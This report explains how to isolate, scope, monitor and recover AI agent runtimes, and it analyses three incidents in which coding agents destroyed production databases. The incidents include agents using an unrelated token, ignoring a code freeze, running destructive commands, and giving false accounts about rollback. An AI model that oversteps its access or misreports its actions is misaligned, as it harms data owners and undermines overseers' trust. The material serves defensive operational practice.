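# Running AI agents in isolated, monitored and recoverable runtimes

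## What an agent runtime is and what it has to guarantee

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over many steps. A tool can be anything that a program will run at the model's request, such as a shell command, a web search or a database query. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. The runtime is the agent's whole environment: the machine, its files and processes, its network access, and the credentials (passwords, keys, tokens) that give the agent access to other systems. Companies have begun to let agents work on live systems, where one wrong command can destroy customer data in seconds. The runtime mostly determines how far such a mistake spreads and whether anyone can repair it.

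### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the earlier input and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

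Codex sends the conversation so far with every query. When it grows too long for the model's input, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is hard to predict which parts later steps will need, so a restriction the user stated at the start of a long run may be missing from the input by the end.

Many runtimes include a sandbox, the confined part where the agent's commands and code execute. A session is one run of an agent, from when its environment starts until that environment ends. Bolin, however, sometimes calls the harness itself "the agent", and Anthropic's engineers use "session" for the log of a run.

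### One command, from text to changed row

In this invented example, a company rents out holiday cottages. It takes 1,200 bookings a day, or 50 an hour on average, and keeps 240,000 in a PostgreSQL database. Customers use its production system, and its staging system is a copy for testing changes. An agent maintains the company's software and the production database. A customer has cancelled by phone, and an engineer asks the agent to update the booking.

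1. The harness sends the request and the list of tools to the company that hosts the model. The credential for this step is the booking company's API key with that provider.
2. The model returns a tool call with the argument `UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 48213`. Nothing outside the harness has changed yet.
3. The harness forwards the call to a database proxy, a small server outside the sandbox, along with a token that identifies the session. The two communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting agents to outside services.
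4. The proxy uses the token to fetch a database password from a vault, which is a separate store for secrets. It then sends the statement to PostgreSQL under an account named `agent_maint`.
5. PostgreSQL checks that `agent_maint` may update the bookings table, changes the row and commits the change, which makes it permanent.
6. The reply, `UPDATE 1`, travels back to the harness, which adds it to the model's next input.

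Anthropic handles credentials in much this way in its own hosted service. In an earlier design, the model's code ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent reads) only had to get the model to read its own environment. Simpler set-ups still keep the database password in a variable inside the sandbox, where the agent runs SQL from a shell.

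The row changes either way, because PostgreSQL checked the account's permission but no component checked whether 48213 was the right booking. The command also never passed through the sandbox. Bolin makes the same point about Codex, whose sandbox covers only the shell tool, leaving MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

### How agent errors differ from those of scripts and administrators

A script contains the same commands on every run, so a colleague can read it beforehand, and a successful test on staging is decent evidence about production. An agent writes new commands each time, so yesterday's clean run is weaker evidence about today's. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on undoing agents' actions, adds that an agent writes and executes commands without human review and may break a production system before its user notices.

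Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees* describes a developer who told a coding agent to "go ahead" with a clean-up of worktrees, which are separate working folders of a code repository. The developer meant that the agent should work out which folders were stale and perhaps show a list. Instead, the agent wrote a loop that removed every folder with the `--force` flag. It had needed the flag for the first removal, where the folder was already gone, but using the flag on the rest switched off git's check for uncommitted work. The branches survived, but the half-finished features in those folders were lost. No reviewer could have caught the loop in advance, because it did not exist until the agent ran it.

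Human administrators also improvise and make this kind of mistake, but they usually read the result of one command and think before typing the next. An agent can make its next call within seconds, and that call builds on what the last one did, even if it was wrong.

Agents may also use whatever access they come across, whereas an administrator who finds someone else's key in a file normally knows to leave it alone. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), a guide to a popular self-hosted agent runtime, notes that the runtime inherits the trust placed in its machine and in every identity it can use. Penligent summarises a report by Jer Crane of the software firm PocketOS that an agent on a staging task found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a production database volume and its backups.

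Microsoft assumes that an agent that browses the web and installs extensions will eventually process malicious input, and it advises operators to put containment and recovery first instead of relying on prevention alone. The advice also applies to mistakes, because an agent that makes a mistake sends the same kinds of tool calls as a hijacked one.

### Five protections and one mistaken delete

Five protections do this work in a runtime, and each answers a different question.

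| Protection | Question it answers | At the booking company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | What can the agent's commands touch on the machine where they run? | A sandbox on a machine with no other use |
| Scope | Which services, data and operations do the runtime's credentials and network rules allow? | `agent_maint` can read and write bookings; it has no access to payments or backups |
| Known state | What was in the runtime before the run, and what has changed since? | A record of the sandbox's software, files, scheduled jobs and saved agent instructions, exact enough to compare and recreate |
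| Monitoring | What is the agent doing now, and can someone stop it? | A log of every tool call and an alarm to the engineer on duty |
| Recoverability | What can the company bring back, how quickly, and with what loss? | Saved states of the sandbox and a nightly backup of the database |

Microsoft's minimum precautions for OpenClaw are close to this list: a dedicated machine, dedicated credentials, regular review of the agent's saved state, backups of that state, and readiness to rebuild. However, those backups hold the agent's working files, and Microsoft tells operators to give the agent only non-sensitive data. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) lists six things a production runtime has to settle: hosting, sessions, files, isolation, credentials and observability. It does not list how to restore a customer's data after a wrong write. The booking company needs a way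 to do this because its agent works on the production database.

Suppose at 14:00 an engineer asks the agent to remove 200 test bookings that staff left in production. The agent finds that test bookings have no customer account attached and generates `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE customer_id IS NULL`. But a quarter of the company's real customers book as guests, without an account. The statement deletes 60,200 rows, including 60,000 real bookings, and PostgreSQL returns no error.

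Isolating the agent in a container or a virtual machine makes no difference here, because the delete went over a connection that the company had set up on purpose. Isolation would have contained a command that wiped the sandbox's own disk.

The account's scope limits what else the agent can damage. `agent_maint` has no rights over the backups or the payment provider, so the agent could not have gone on to erase backups or issue refunds. Removing the account's right to delete bookings would have prevented this damage, but the agent needed that right to do its job. Keeping the password in a vault doesn't help, because a vault protects against theft of the credential and the agent didn't need to steal it.

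The log records the exact statement and the number of rows, and an alarm on large deletes might reach the engineer within a minute, but the rows are gone by then. Monitoring can still prevent the next mistake, for instance if the agent sees a sudden drop in bookings and starts to "repair" related tables. The engineer can also use the log to identify which rows to look for.

A known state helps the company find what the agent left behind. If the agent had saved its statement as a nightly clean-up job, the company could restore every booking and lose them all again the following night. Comparing the runtime with its recorded state would expose the job. Microsoft warns that attacks can leave similar traces, which may appear as subtle configuration changes instead of obvious malware. The recorded state does not include the bookings, so the company would have to restore them from a copy of the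 database.

### Checkpoint, replica and backup

A checkpoint is a saved state of a run that the operator can restore. Rollback means returning files, processes or agent state to an earlier checkpoint. (SQL's `ROLLBACK` command can only abandon changes that the database has not yet committed.) Guo and colleagues explain that checkpoints in agent frameworks save things like conversation history, while those in sandboxes save files and processes. Neither kind includes a remote database. If the company rolls its sandbox back to 13:59, the 60,200 rows will still be missing, and the rollback will also erase any local report in which the agent listed its deletions.

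A replica is a second copy of the database that continuously follows the first. It protects against a broken machine but offers almost no protection against a bad command, because it copies the command's effects too. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* gives a typical lag of under a second for one of its replicated databases, and warns that replication may not protect against corruption or deletion unless the operator also keeps older versions or point-in-time backups. AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL* describes a setting that deliberately holds changes back from a replica for up to 24 hours. With a delay of one hour, the booking company would have until 15:00 to notice the delete and pause the replica.

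A backup is a copy of data that survives the loss of the original and of the system holding it. It must therefore be outside the original's failure domain, which is everything that a single fault, command or credential can destroy together. A nightly copy on the same storage volume as the database is in the same failure domain. So is a copy on another continent if `agent_maint` has permission to delete both.

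### How much loss, and for how long

Operators express their recovery needs as two targets. AWS's *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)* stresses that the organisation sets both, based on how much an interruption would harm it.

The recovery point objective (RPO) is the longest stretch of recent data, measured in time, that the operator accepts losing. If the RPO is 15 minutes and a delete happens at 14:00, the restored database must contain every booking made up to 13:45.

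The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time the operator accepts for restoring service. With an RTO of two hours, the booking site must be working properly again by 16:00.

Definitions of the RPO differ slightly. *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the point in time to which data must be recovered. *Recovery Point Objective*, from SNIA's storage industry dictionary, defines it as a period before the failure, as this report does, and allows a value of zero.

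The company's 02:00 backup is too old to meet an RPO of 15 minutes, which allows for the loss of 12 or 13 bookings. Restoring the whole database from it after the 14:00 delete would lose 12 hours of data, or about 600 bookings. Engineers could instead copy only the missing guest bookings from the backup into the live database. That would lose only the roughly 150 guest bookings made since 02:00, but it is more delicate work and might overrun the RTO. The company can find out whether it would with a restore drill, in which staff restore a backup, check the result and time the process. According to AWS, even a more expensive system that runs in several regions at once takes some time to recover from deleted data, and it recovers to a point before someone discovered the loss.

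Meanwhile the site has been listing cottages as free because their guests' records were deleted. By 16:00 it will have taken about 100 new bookings, some for cottages that another guest has already paid for. It has charged cards and sent confirmation emails. These are external effects, meaning changes in systems outside the checkpoint, and restoring the company's database does not reverse them either. The company needs compensating actions, which are new operations that reverse or offset earlier ones. It can refund a double booking, but it cannot remove a confirmation email from the customer's inbox and can only send a correction.

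## How agents have destroyed production data, and what was recovered

Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted the production data of three small organisations whose owners then published detailed accounts. All three got their data back, each from a copy that the owner had thought was lost or had not known existed.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building a web app on Replit, where users describe an app in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. By SaaStr's count, the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

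Lemkin had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. He repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters, and the agent's file of standing instructions contained a similar rule. But the freeze existed only as text in the model's input, and SaaStr says Replit's platform had no way to enforce it.

Until a later fix, Replit's apps used a single database for development and live customer data, so the agent did not need to find a credential or get around a restriction. Replit acknowledged this in its announcement of the fix, carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur. SaaStr had not realised that the database was shared.

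It is less certain which command deleted the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces a message in which the agent named it as `npm run db:push`. In projects that use Drizzle, a library for managing database tables, this command normally alters the tables to match the definitions in the code. According to the longer excerpt in 80 Level, the agent ran it because the database already appeared empty, and treated it as safe because Drizzle had reported no changes. If the database was empty by then, an earlier step must have removed the rows. We can't tell from the message, because a model writes such an explanation after the fact and it may not match the log. However, SFist (2025) reproduces a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

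The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. On 19 July, a day after he made the deletion public, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked, in a post quoted in the AI Incident Database. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already said that a rollback reverts database changes. The database company Neon describes how Replit's checkpoints came to save the database together with the code, a feature that Replit announced in May 2025. Lemkin was lucky to be using a platform with this feature, since most agent checkpoints leave the database out.

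SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. This lack of access is enough to explain the false answer, because a model without the relevant facts will often produce a plausible guess. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the answer.

Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data himself, but according to an interview with Masad quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered it. Lemkin's post suggests that Replit's ordinary rollback function restored the data. None of these accounts reports a lasting loss. The agent claimed to have destroyed "months of work", but it was nine days of work.

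### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He published a timeline as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

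Both sites depended on Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes what that file lists.

1. Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform set-up that already managed the course platform, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had advised him to keep the two apart.
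2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the infrastructure as non-existent and started to build it again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources and cancelled, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
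4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent then announced that it could not finish with the command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources in the first place. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

At about 11 pm the command deleted the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers.

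Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake produced the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` would have removed only those if the state file had listed nothing else. The command became dangerous when the correct record of production arrived halfway through the clean-up. Grigorev was watching and had read the agent's reason for the command, but he had not checked which resources it would delete.

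AWS made a snapshot of the database every night at 2 am, but Grigorev could find none in his console. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and an engineer replied about 40 minutes after he filed a new ticket. AWS confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but its staff could still see one snapshot that he couldn't. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

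The restored table of course answers held 1,943,200 rows, and Grigorev reports that all the homework was visible. If the surviving snapshot was taken at 2 am, 21 hours before the deletion, a few late submissions may be missing. Before AWS found the snapshot, he had been planning how to rebuild the current course and expected to lose the older ones permanently.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent, which was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging. Crane published an account of what happened the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

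The agent encountered a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume and the production database on it in nine seconds.

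The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume.

Accounts of the damage differ mainly because they describe different days. On Saturday, Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while drivers arrived to collect cars that the system no longer showed as reserved. Some new customers were missing from the restored database even though the payment company Stripe was still billing them. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) matches this stage. It reports "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Crane, however, said 30 hours was how long he had gone without a firm answer from Railway,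 and by then his customers were already working again with incomplete data.

Railway recovered the missing months of data that weekend. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows his post with Monday's date, perhaps because of a time difference. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restore took 30 minutes once they were in contact. PocketOS waited about two days for it, although Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of discovering the deletion.

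In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The account contradicts Crane on two other points.

Crane wrote that Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume, and he quoted its documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the API request had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Both can be right, because Crane was describing the backups that customers could see and use. But a customer could hardly have counted on the offsite copies. Another customer, who lost a database volume on 13 April, asked for any snapshot that Railway's infrastructure might hold. An employee replied in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate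 and permanent.

Crane also wrote that every Railway token has full powers. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but Crane's was the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick. None of the token types he lists for scripts is restricted to a single job, such as managing domains.

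### The three cases compared

| | Replit and SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Build a web app; a freeze was in force | Move another website, then delete duplicates | Routine work in staging |
| Access used | One database for both testing and live data | Terraform and AWS rights over production | Account-wide token from an unrelated file |
| Destructive call | `npm run db:push`, according to the agent | `terraform destroy` | `volumeDelete` through Railway's API |
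| Surviving copy | Replit's checkpoints | A snapshot that only AWS could see | Backups held by Railway |
| Time to recovery | About a day | About 24 hours | About two days |
| Final loss | None reported | None reported; perhaps some late submissions | None reported after the recovery |
| Missing protection | Scope: development work reached live data | Known state: nobody checked the state file. Scope: a clean-up could delete production. Recoverability: snapshots went with the database | Isolation: the agent could read an unrelated token. Scope: the token could delete volumes. Recoverability: no recent backup outside Railway |

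Better monitoring would have done little in any of the three incidents, because Lemkin and Grigorev were both working with their agents at the time and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

### The dispute over blame

Crane published the agent's explanation as a confession because it listed the safety rules the agent had broken. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, objected that a language model asked to explain itself just produces text that suits the question. That is a fair objection to treating the explanation as evidence of why the agent acted, and the Replit agent's false answer about rollback supports it. But it does not excuse the model, which deleted a volume nobody had asked it to delete, even though Crane had paid for a leading model and given it explicit rules. Claude Code's behaviour in Grigorev's case was more mixed, because it first gave him good advice,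 which he overruled.

Crane complained that Cursor's documentation promised guardrails that could stop tool calls capable of destroying a production environment. Some commenters thought he was entitled to rely on that promise. Others replied that he should have known no vendor can guarantee what a language model will do. Crane concluded that instructions in a prompt are only advice, and that the systems receiving an agent's requests have to enforce the limits. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data had been recovered.

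Crane's main complaint about Railway was that its API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation. Several programmers found this complaint odd, since APIs are meant for programs, and an agent trying to delete a volume would simply confirm. One described a better design he had built, in which the first request returns a list of what would be deleted and a one-time code, and only a second request containing that code deletes anything. This helps if a person reads the list before the second request is sent. Crane wanted a person involved in every destructive action, but another commenter replied that this would make it impossible to automate deletion.

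Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, and after the incident the company extended this delay to its API. The delay gives people time to notice a mistaken deletion, whether a person or an agent requested it. The strongest point against Railway is that it already had this protection and had left it out of the API. Madden (2026) generalises the argument in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the blog of Prisma, which sells database tools. He calls such incidents failures of tools, not of agents.

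Most of the anger on Hacker News was directed at Crane, for leaving a powerful token where the agent could access it and keeping no recent backup with another provider. Grigorev likewise wrote that his incident was his own fault, because he had let the agent run Terraform commands and relied on backups he had never fully tested. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* also attributes the loss to poor supervision. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev discusses why limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

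The operators were not equally to blame. Grigorev controlled every permission involved, and the agent had warned him. Lemkin could have read the rollback guide, but he could not have given the agent a separate development database, because Replit did not yet provide one. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases within days. Crane falls somewhere between them. He stored the token and lacked an independent backup, but Railway issued a token with far broader permissions than its purpose required and let it delete data immediately.

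The argument matters less than it seems for deciding what to do next, because operators can narrow their own credentials and keep their own backups today, but have to wait for a vendor to change a model or an API.

### Why publicised cases give no error rate

Reports of deletions continued after PocketOS. One case in July 2026 involved Claude Opus 5 and the database host Supabase, and 48,000 files were reportedly deleted in September. In October, Tom's Hardware reported that an agent had deleted a television edit.

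A list like this cannot show how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many cases are missing. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, but *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, by a Railway customer posting as johanstivenrengifo, received no replies. It described how the platform's built-in agent deleted the database and its disk when asked to analyse a connection error. Other operators may never report a deletion because they are embarrassed or because they restored the data quickly.

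The number of sessions in which an agent could have deleted production data is also unknown. Three deletions would be alarming if there had been 3,000 such sessions but a very good record if there had been 30 million, and news coverage would look the same in either case. Even a correct overall figure would mix agents that could only read a database with agents that had its owner's full rights. It would also mix different models. Lemkin was apparently using Claude 4 Sonnet, according to heise online, while Crane's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

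The three full recoveries are also a poor guide to the chance of getting data back. Grigorev's recovery depended on a snapshot he could not see, and Railway's chief executive stepped in after Crane's post spread widely. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April had asked Railway for the same kind of help, and Railway had replied with a copy of the rule.

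## Estimating what an agent error will cost

An operator can't learn from news reports how often agents destroy data, but still has to decide how much to spend on preventing errors and how much on recovering from them. A short formula for the expected yearly loss can inform that decision, even when some of its inputs are guesses. The expected loss is an average over many years, and at the error rate used below, most years have no damage.

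E = λ[(1 − p)(c(Td + Tr) + vΔ) + pL + R]

The formula multiplies the number of damaging errors a year, λ (lambda), by the average cost of one error. The restore works with probability 1 − p, in which case the company pays for the hours of downtime and the data it could not recover. The restore fails with probability p, in which case the company loses L, which already includes the resulting downtime. R is added in both cases because restoring a database does not reverse a payment.

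| Symbol | Meaning | Booking company (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ | Damaging agent errors a year | 0.5 |
| p | Chance that the restore fails | 0.3 |
| c | Cost of an hour's downtime | $2,000 |
| Td | Hours until someone detects the error | 1 |
| Tr | Hours from detection to restored service | 4 |
| v | Value of an hour's data | $500 |
| Δ | Hours of data lost | 24 |
| L | Loss if the company can restore nothing | $2 million |
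| R | Cost of effects that no restore reverses | $0 |

### Putting a price on an hour

The two hourly rates, c and v, come from older work on storage systems by Keeton, Santos and colleagues (2004). *Designing for disasters* sets one price for each hour of outage and another for each hour of lost updates. It argues that managers make fewer mistakes when they estimate these prices than when they choose recovery targets directly. The two prices can differ widely. In the paper's examples, an hour's outage costs an online retailer's web server $500,000, but an hour of lost data costs only $500, because the retailer can replace the data from other sources. For a company's internal documents, the paper reverses the two figures.

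In *A Simple Way to Estimate the Cost of Downtime*, Patterson (2002) calculates c by multiplying the hourly cost of all staff by the share who cannot work, multiplying hourly revenue by the share affected, and adding the results. Using Amazon's figures at the time, he estimated about $550,000 an hour, over 40% of it for idle staff.

Suppose the booking company has 20 staff who cost $40 an hour each, and an outage idles 25% of them, which costs $200 an hour. The company earns $45 on each of its 50 bookings an hour and expects to lose 80% of that income during an outage, which adds $1,800 an hour. Both percentages are guesses, and Patterson accepts that such an estimate will be rough. Some customers will book later instead, and an hour's outage costs more on a busy Saturday than on a Sunday night.

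For v, the company assumes that reconstructing one lost booking from payment records and emails takes $10 of staff time, so losing an hour's 50 bookings costs $500. L covers the cost of rebuilding what staff can of all 240,000 bookings, plus refunds, compensation and lost business from customers who never return. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls this kind of exercise a business impact analysis. An organisation traces which of its processes depend on a system, then describes how a disruption would affect them.

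The value of Δ assumes the worst case for a nightly backup, in which an error occurs just before the next backup starts. However, the period of lost data can be longer than the interval between backups. Keeton and colleagues calculate that a site with full backups every four hours could lose 12 hours of data in a disaster, because the newest tapes would still be in the building.

### The yearly loss, worked through

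If the restore works, the error costs $10,000 for five hours of downtime and $12,000 for 24 hours of lost data. The restore works in 70% of cases, so this contributes $15,400 to the average cost of an error. A failed restore costs $2 million and happens in the other 30% of cases, so it contributes $600,000. The average error therefore costs $615,400, and with one error every two years, E is $307,700.

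More than 97% of that comes from failed restores. The next table shows how E changes when the company improves one or more inputs and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | $307,700 |
| Half as many errors (λ = 0.25) | $153,850 |
| Restore in two hours instead of four | $306,300 |
| Lose at most five minutes of data | $303,500 |
| Restore fails 2% of the time instead of 30% | $30,800 |
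| Restore fails 2% of the time and loses at most five minutes | $24,900 |

More frequent backups save the company almost nothing as long as three restores in ten fail. Lowering p by one percentage point saves about $9,900 a year. To reach $24,900 by preventing errors alone, the company would have to cut λ to about 0.04, or one damaging error every 25 years.

The result does not depend much on the invented prices. Pricing an hour's downtime at $10,000 raises the starting figure only to $321,700. L matters more. If losing everything cost $200,000 instead of $2 million, E would start at $37,700. Halving the errors would reduce it to about $18,900, and better recovery would reduce it to about $6,900. Halving the errors would reduce E more than better recovery only if L were below about $16,500, in which case losing the whole database would cost less than an ordinary restore.

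The formula includes the benefit of each improvement but not its cost. Halving an agent's errors might take only a better model or tighter permissions, and the company can do that as well as fix its backups. The formula still shows where to look first, and restore drills are the way to measure p.

### From the result to recovery targets

Keeton and colleagues' design tool searches for the system with the lowest total of running costs and expected losses. The RPO and RTO are the worst-case data loss and recovery time of the design it chooses, so the operator does not have to set them. In one run, each extra network link shortened recovery, but the sixth cost more than it saved.

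The booking company can do the same on paper once it has brought p down to 2%. Each hour of lost data then costs it 0.5 × 0.98 × $500, or $245 a year. Suppose it can choose between three arrangements, at invented prices:

- The existing nightly backup costs nothing extra and leaves an expected data loss of $5,880 a year.
- Hourly copies cost $300 a year and leave $245, a total of $545.
- Continuous archiving of the database's change log costs $400 a year and leaves about $20, a total of $420.

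The company chooses the archive, which loses at most five minutes of data when it works normally. It might set its RPO at 15 minutes to allow for a late upload, since the extra ten minutes would cost only $41 a year.

Each hour of downtime adds 0.5 × 0.98 × $2,000, or $980, to the expected annual loss. An alarm that cuts detection from an hour to 15 minutes saves $735 and is worth buying at $300. A prepared restore server that cuts the restore from four hours to 1.75 hours saves $2,205 and is worth buying at $1,500. With both, the outage lasts two hours. A delayed replica that is ready to take over could cut that to half an hour, but it would save only another $1,470 and might cost $12,000. The company therefore sets its RTO at two hours, counted from the moment of the error. Its expected loss is now about $22,000, of which $20,000 still comes from failed restores.

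Two corrections can change these targets. The same equipment also helps after disk failures and staff mistakes, so the company should count every incident that would need it. As Keeton and colleagues point out, more frequent failures affect the calculation in the same way as higher hourly prices. With two restores a year from all causes, the replica would save $5,880 a year, which is still too little to justify it. If a law or a customer contract requires a shorter time than the calculation does, the company has to meet that requirement.

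Δ is also easy to underestimate. If the company notices the delete at 15:00 and restores its whole database to 13:59, it loses the bookings that customers made in between. The loss stays at five minutes only if engineers save those bookings first and add them back afterwards. Otherwise it is an hour and five minutes. The difference hardly matters here at $500 an hour, but slow detection could be the largest part of the data loss for a business whose data is worth far more per hour.

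### Where the average misleads

The average annual cost doesn't show how likely a ruinous loss is. With λ at 0.5 and p at 0.3, the company has about a 14% chance of an unrecoverable loss in any one year. With p at 0.02, the chance is about 1% a year, or nearly 10% over ten years. If the company has $1 million in reserve, a $2 million loss would bankrupt it, even if the average cost is only $24,900 a year, so it needs a separate limit on the chance of such a loss. If it accepts no more than one in 500 years, p has to be 0.004 or lower.

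L is also a guess at an amount that varies widely. WitnessAI (2026), a security company, asked executives what AI-related incidents had cost them in the past year. It reports that 43% put the total at $2 million or more, and 17% put it between $10 million and $24.9 million. These are estimates from large firms, published by a company that sells protection, but they suggest that a single value for L can be wrong by a factor of ten.

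More seriously, the error and the failed restore may have the same cause. A drill tests whether staff can restore a backup that exists, not whether the agent's mistake would have deleted the backup too, as happened with the copies that DataTalks.Club and PocketOS could see. Suppose drills fail 2% of the time, but one damaging error in four also destroys the backup. Then p is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 26.5%, and E is about $268,700. The company would get almost none of the benefit even though nearly all its drills succeed. Keeton and colleagues' method does not help with this, because they left failures of the second copy to future work.

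R includes the cost of leaked data, so setting R to zero assumes that the agent never leaks any. If one damaging error in 20 exposes customer records at a cost of $1 million, R averages $50,000 and adds $25,000 a year. That doubles the improved figure, and backups can't reduce the added cost. Even the mistaken delete in this example adds to R, because guests with double bookings will want refunds.

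Recovery can also add to R. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, built 96 test workflows in which an agent made a payment, sent a message or changed a remote resource. They interrupted each one between the action and the saving of its checkpoint, then let the agent framework recover. In 90 cases the resumed agent repeated something it had already done. Saving the checkpoint before the action did not help, because in 93 cases the agent skipped an action that had never happened.

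The least certain input is λ. A year without a damaging error is only weak evidence that λ is low, because even at a true rate of three a year there is a 5% chance of seeing none. Surveys are not enough to determine λ either. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a Salt Labs survey in which 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected an unintended agent action in the past 12 months. More than four in ten of those said an agent had modified or deleted data, which is about a fifth of all the organisations surveyed. This figure cannot be converted into a rate for one agent with access to one database, because most of the organisations run more than ten agents, some of the incidents are only suspected, and a modified record may have done no harm.

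The choice of what to fix first does not depend on λ. Because λ multiplies everything else, better recovery cuts the booking company's expected loss by a factor of 12 whether errors happen weekly or once in 20 years. But λ does affect how much the company should be willing to pay for better recovery.

### The survey behind the 79%

Wu and colleagues open their paper by citing a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had undone something an agent did, and 42% said an agent's failure had cost them revenue. Their source is *The Kore.ai Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026), commissioned by Kore.ai, which sells a platform for running agents. The survey firm Propeller Insights questioned 408 IT and engineering leaders in the United States, all of whom had agents in production.

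Kore.ai has defined the 79% in two ways that cannot both be right. Its press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026), gives it as the share of organisations that have had to reverse something an agent did. The report itself gives it as the share of "consequential autonomous actions" that staff had to reverse by hand, and a later company article, *Are your AI agents production-ready?* (2026), repeats this as 79.4%. It is hard to believe that companies would keep running agents that got four out of five important actions wrong. According to a note at the end of the report, percentages are shares of respondents, so Wu and colleagues were probably right to treat the figure as a share of organisations.

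It is unclear whether every respondent was asked about reversing an action. Only 82% said that their agents had taken consequential actions. If Propeller Insights put the follow-up question only to them, about 65% of all respondents had reversed an action.

Kore.ai says 42% of survey respondents reported measurable revenue loss as a direct result of an agent failure in production. It gives no amounts, so a single lost sale counts the same as a year's lost revenue. IT Brew's *AI enterprise deployment has governance, security concerns* cites the same figure but attributes the losses to security incidents.

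The description of the sample is hard to trust. The companies had 1,001 to 5,000 employees according to the report, but 2,000 or more according to the press release. The press release also calls the respondents, who were aged 34 to 50, representative of the US population by age. It gives a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points, but even a random sample of 408 would have one of nearly 5, and these respondents came from only four states.

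The survey is fair evidence that companies often have to undo what their agents did. It can't be used to estimate λ, because Kore.ai doesn't report the period covered or the number of errors per agent, and doesn't distinguish restoring a database from correcting a support ticket. A high count of reversals can even be a good sign. The communications company Sinch surveyed more than 2,500 leaders about agents in customer service, and 74% said they had shut down or rolled back an agent. The figure was 81% among those with fully mature guardrails. Sinch's explanation, in ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, is that better monitoring finds more failures. Companies may also have built their guardrails after a failure.

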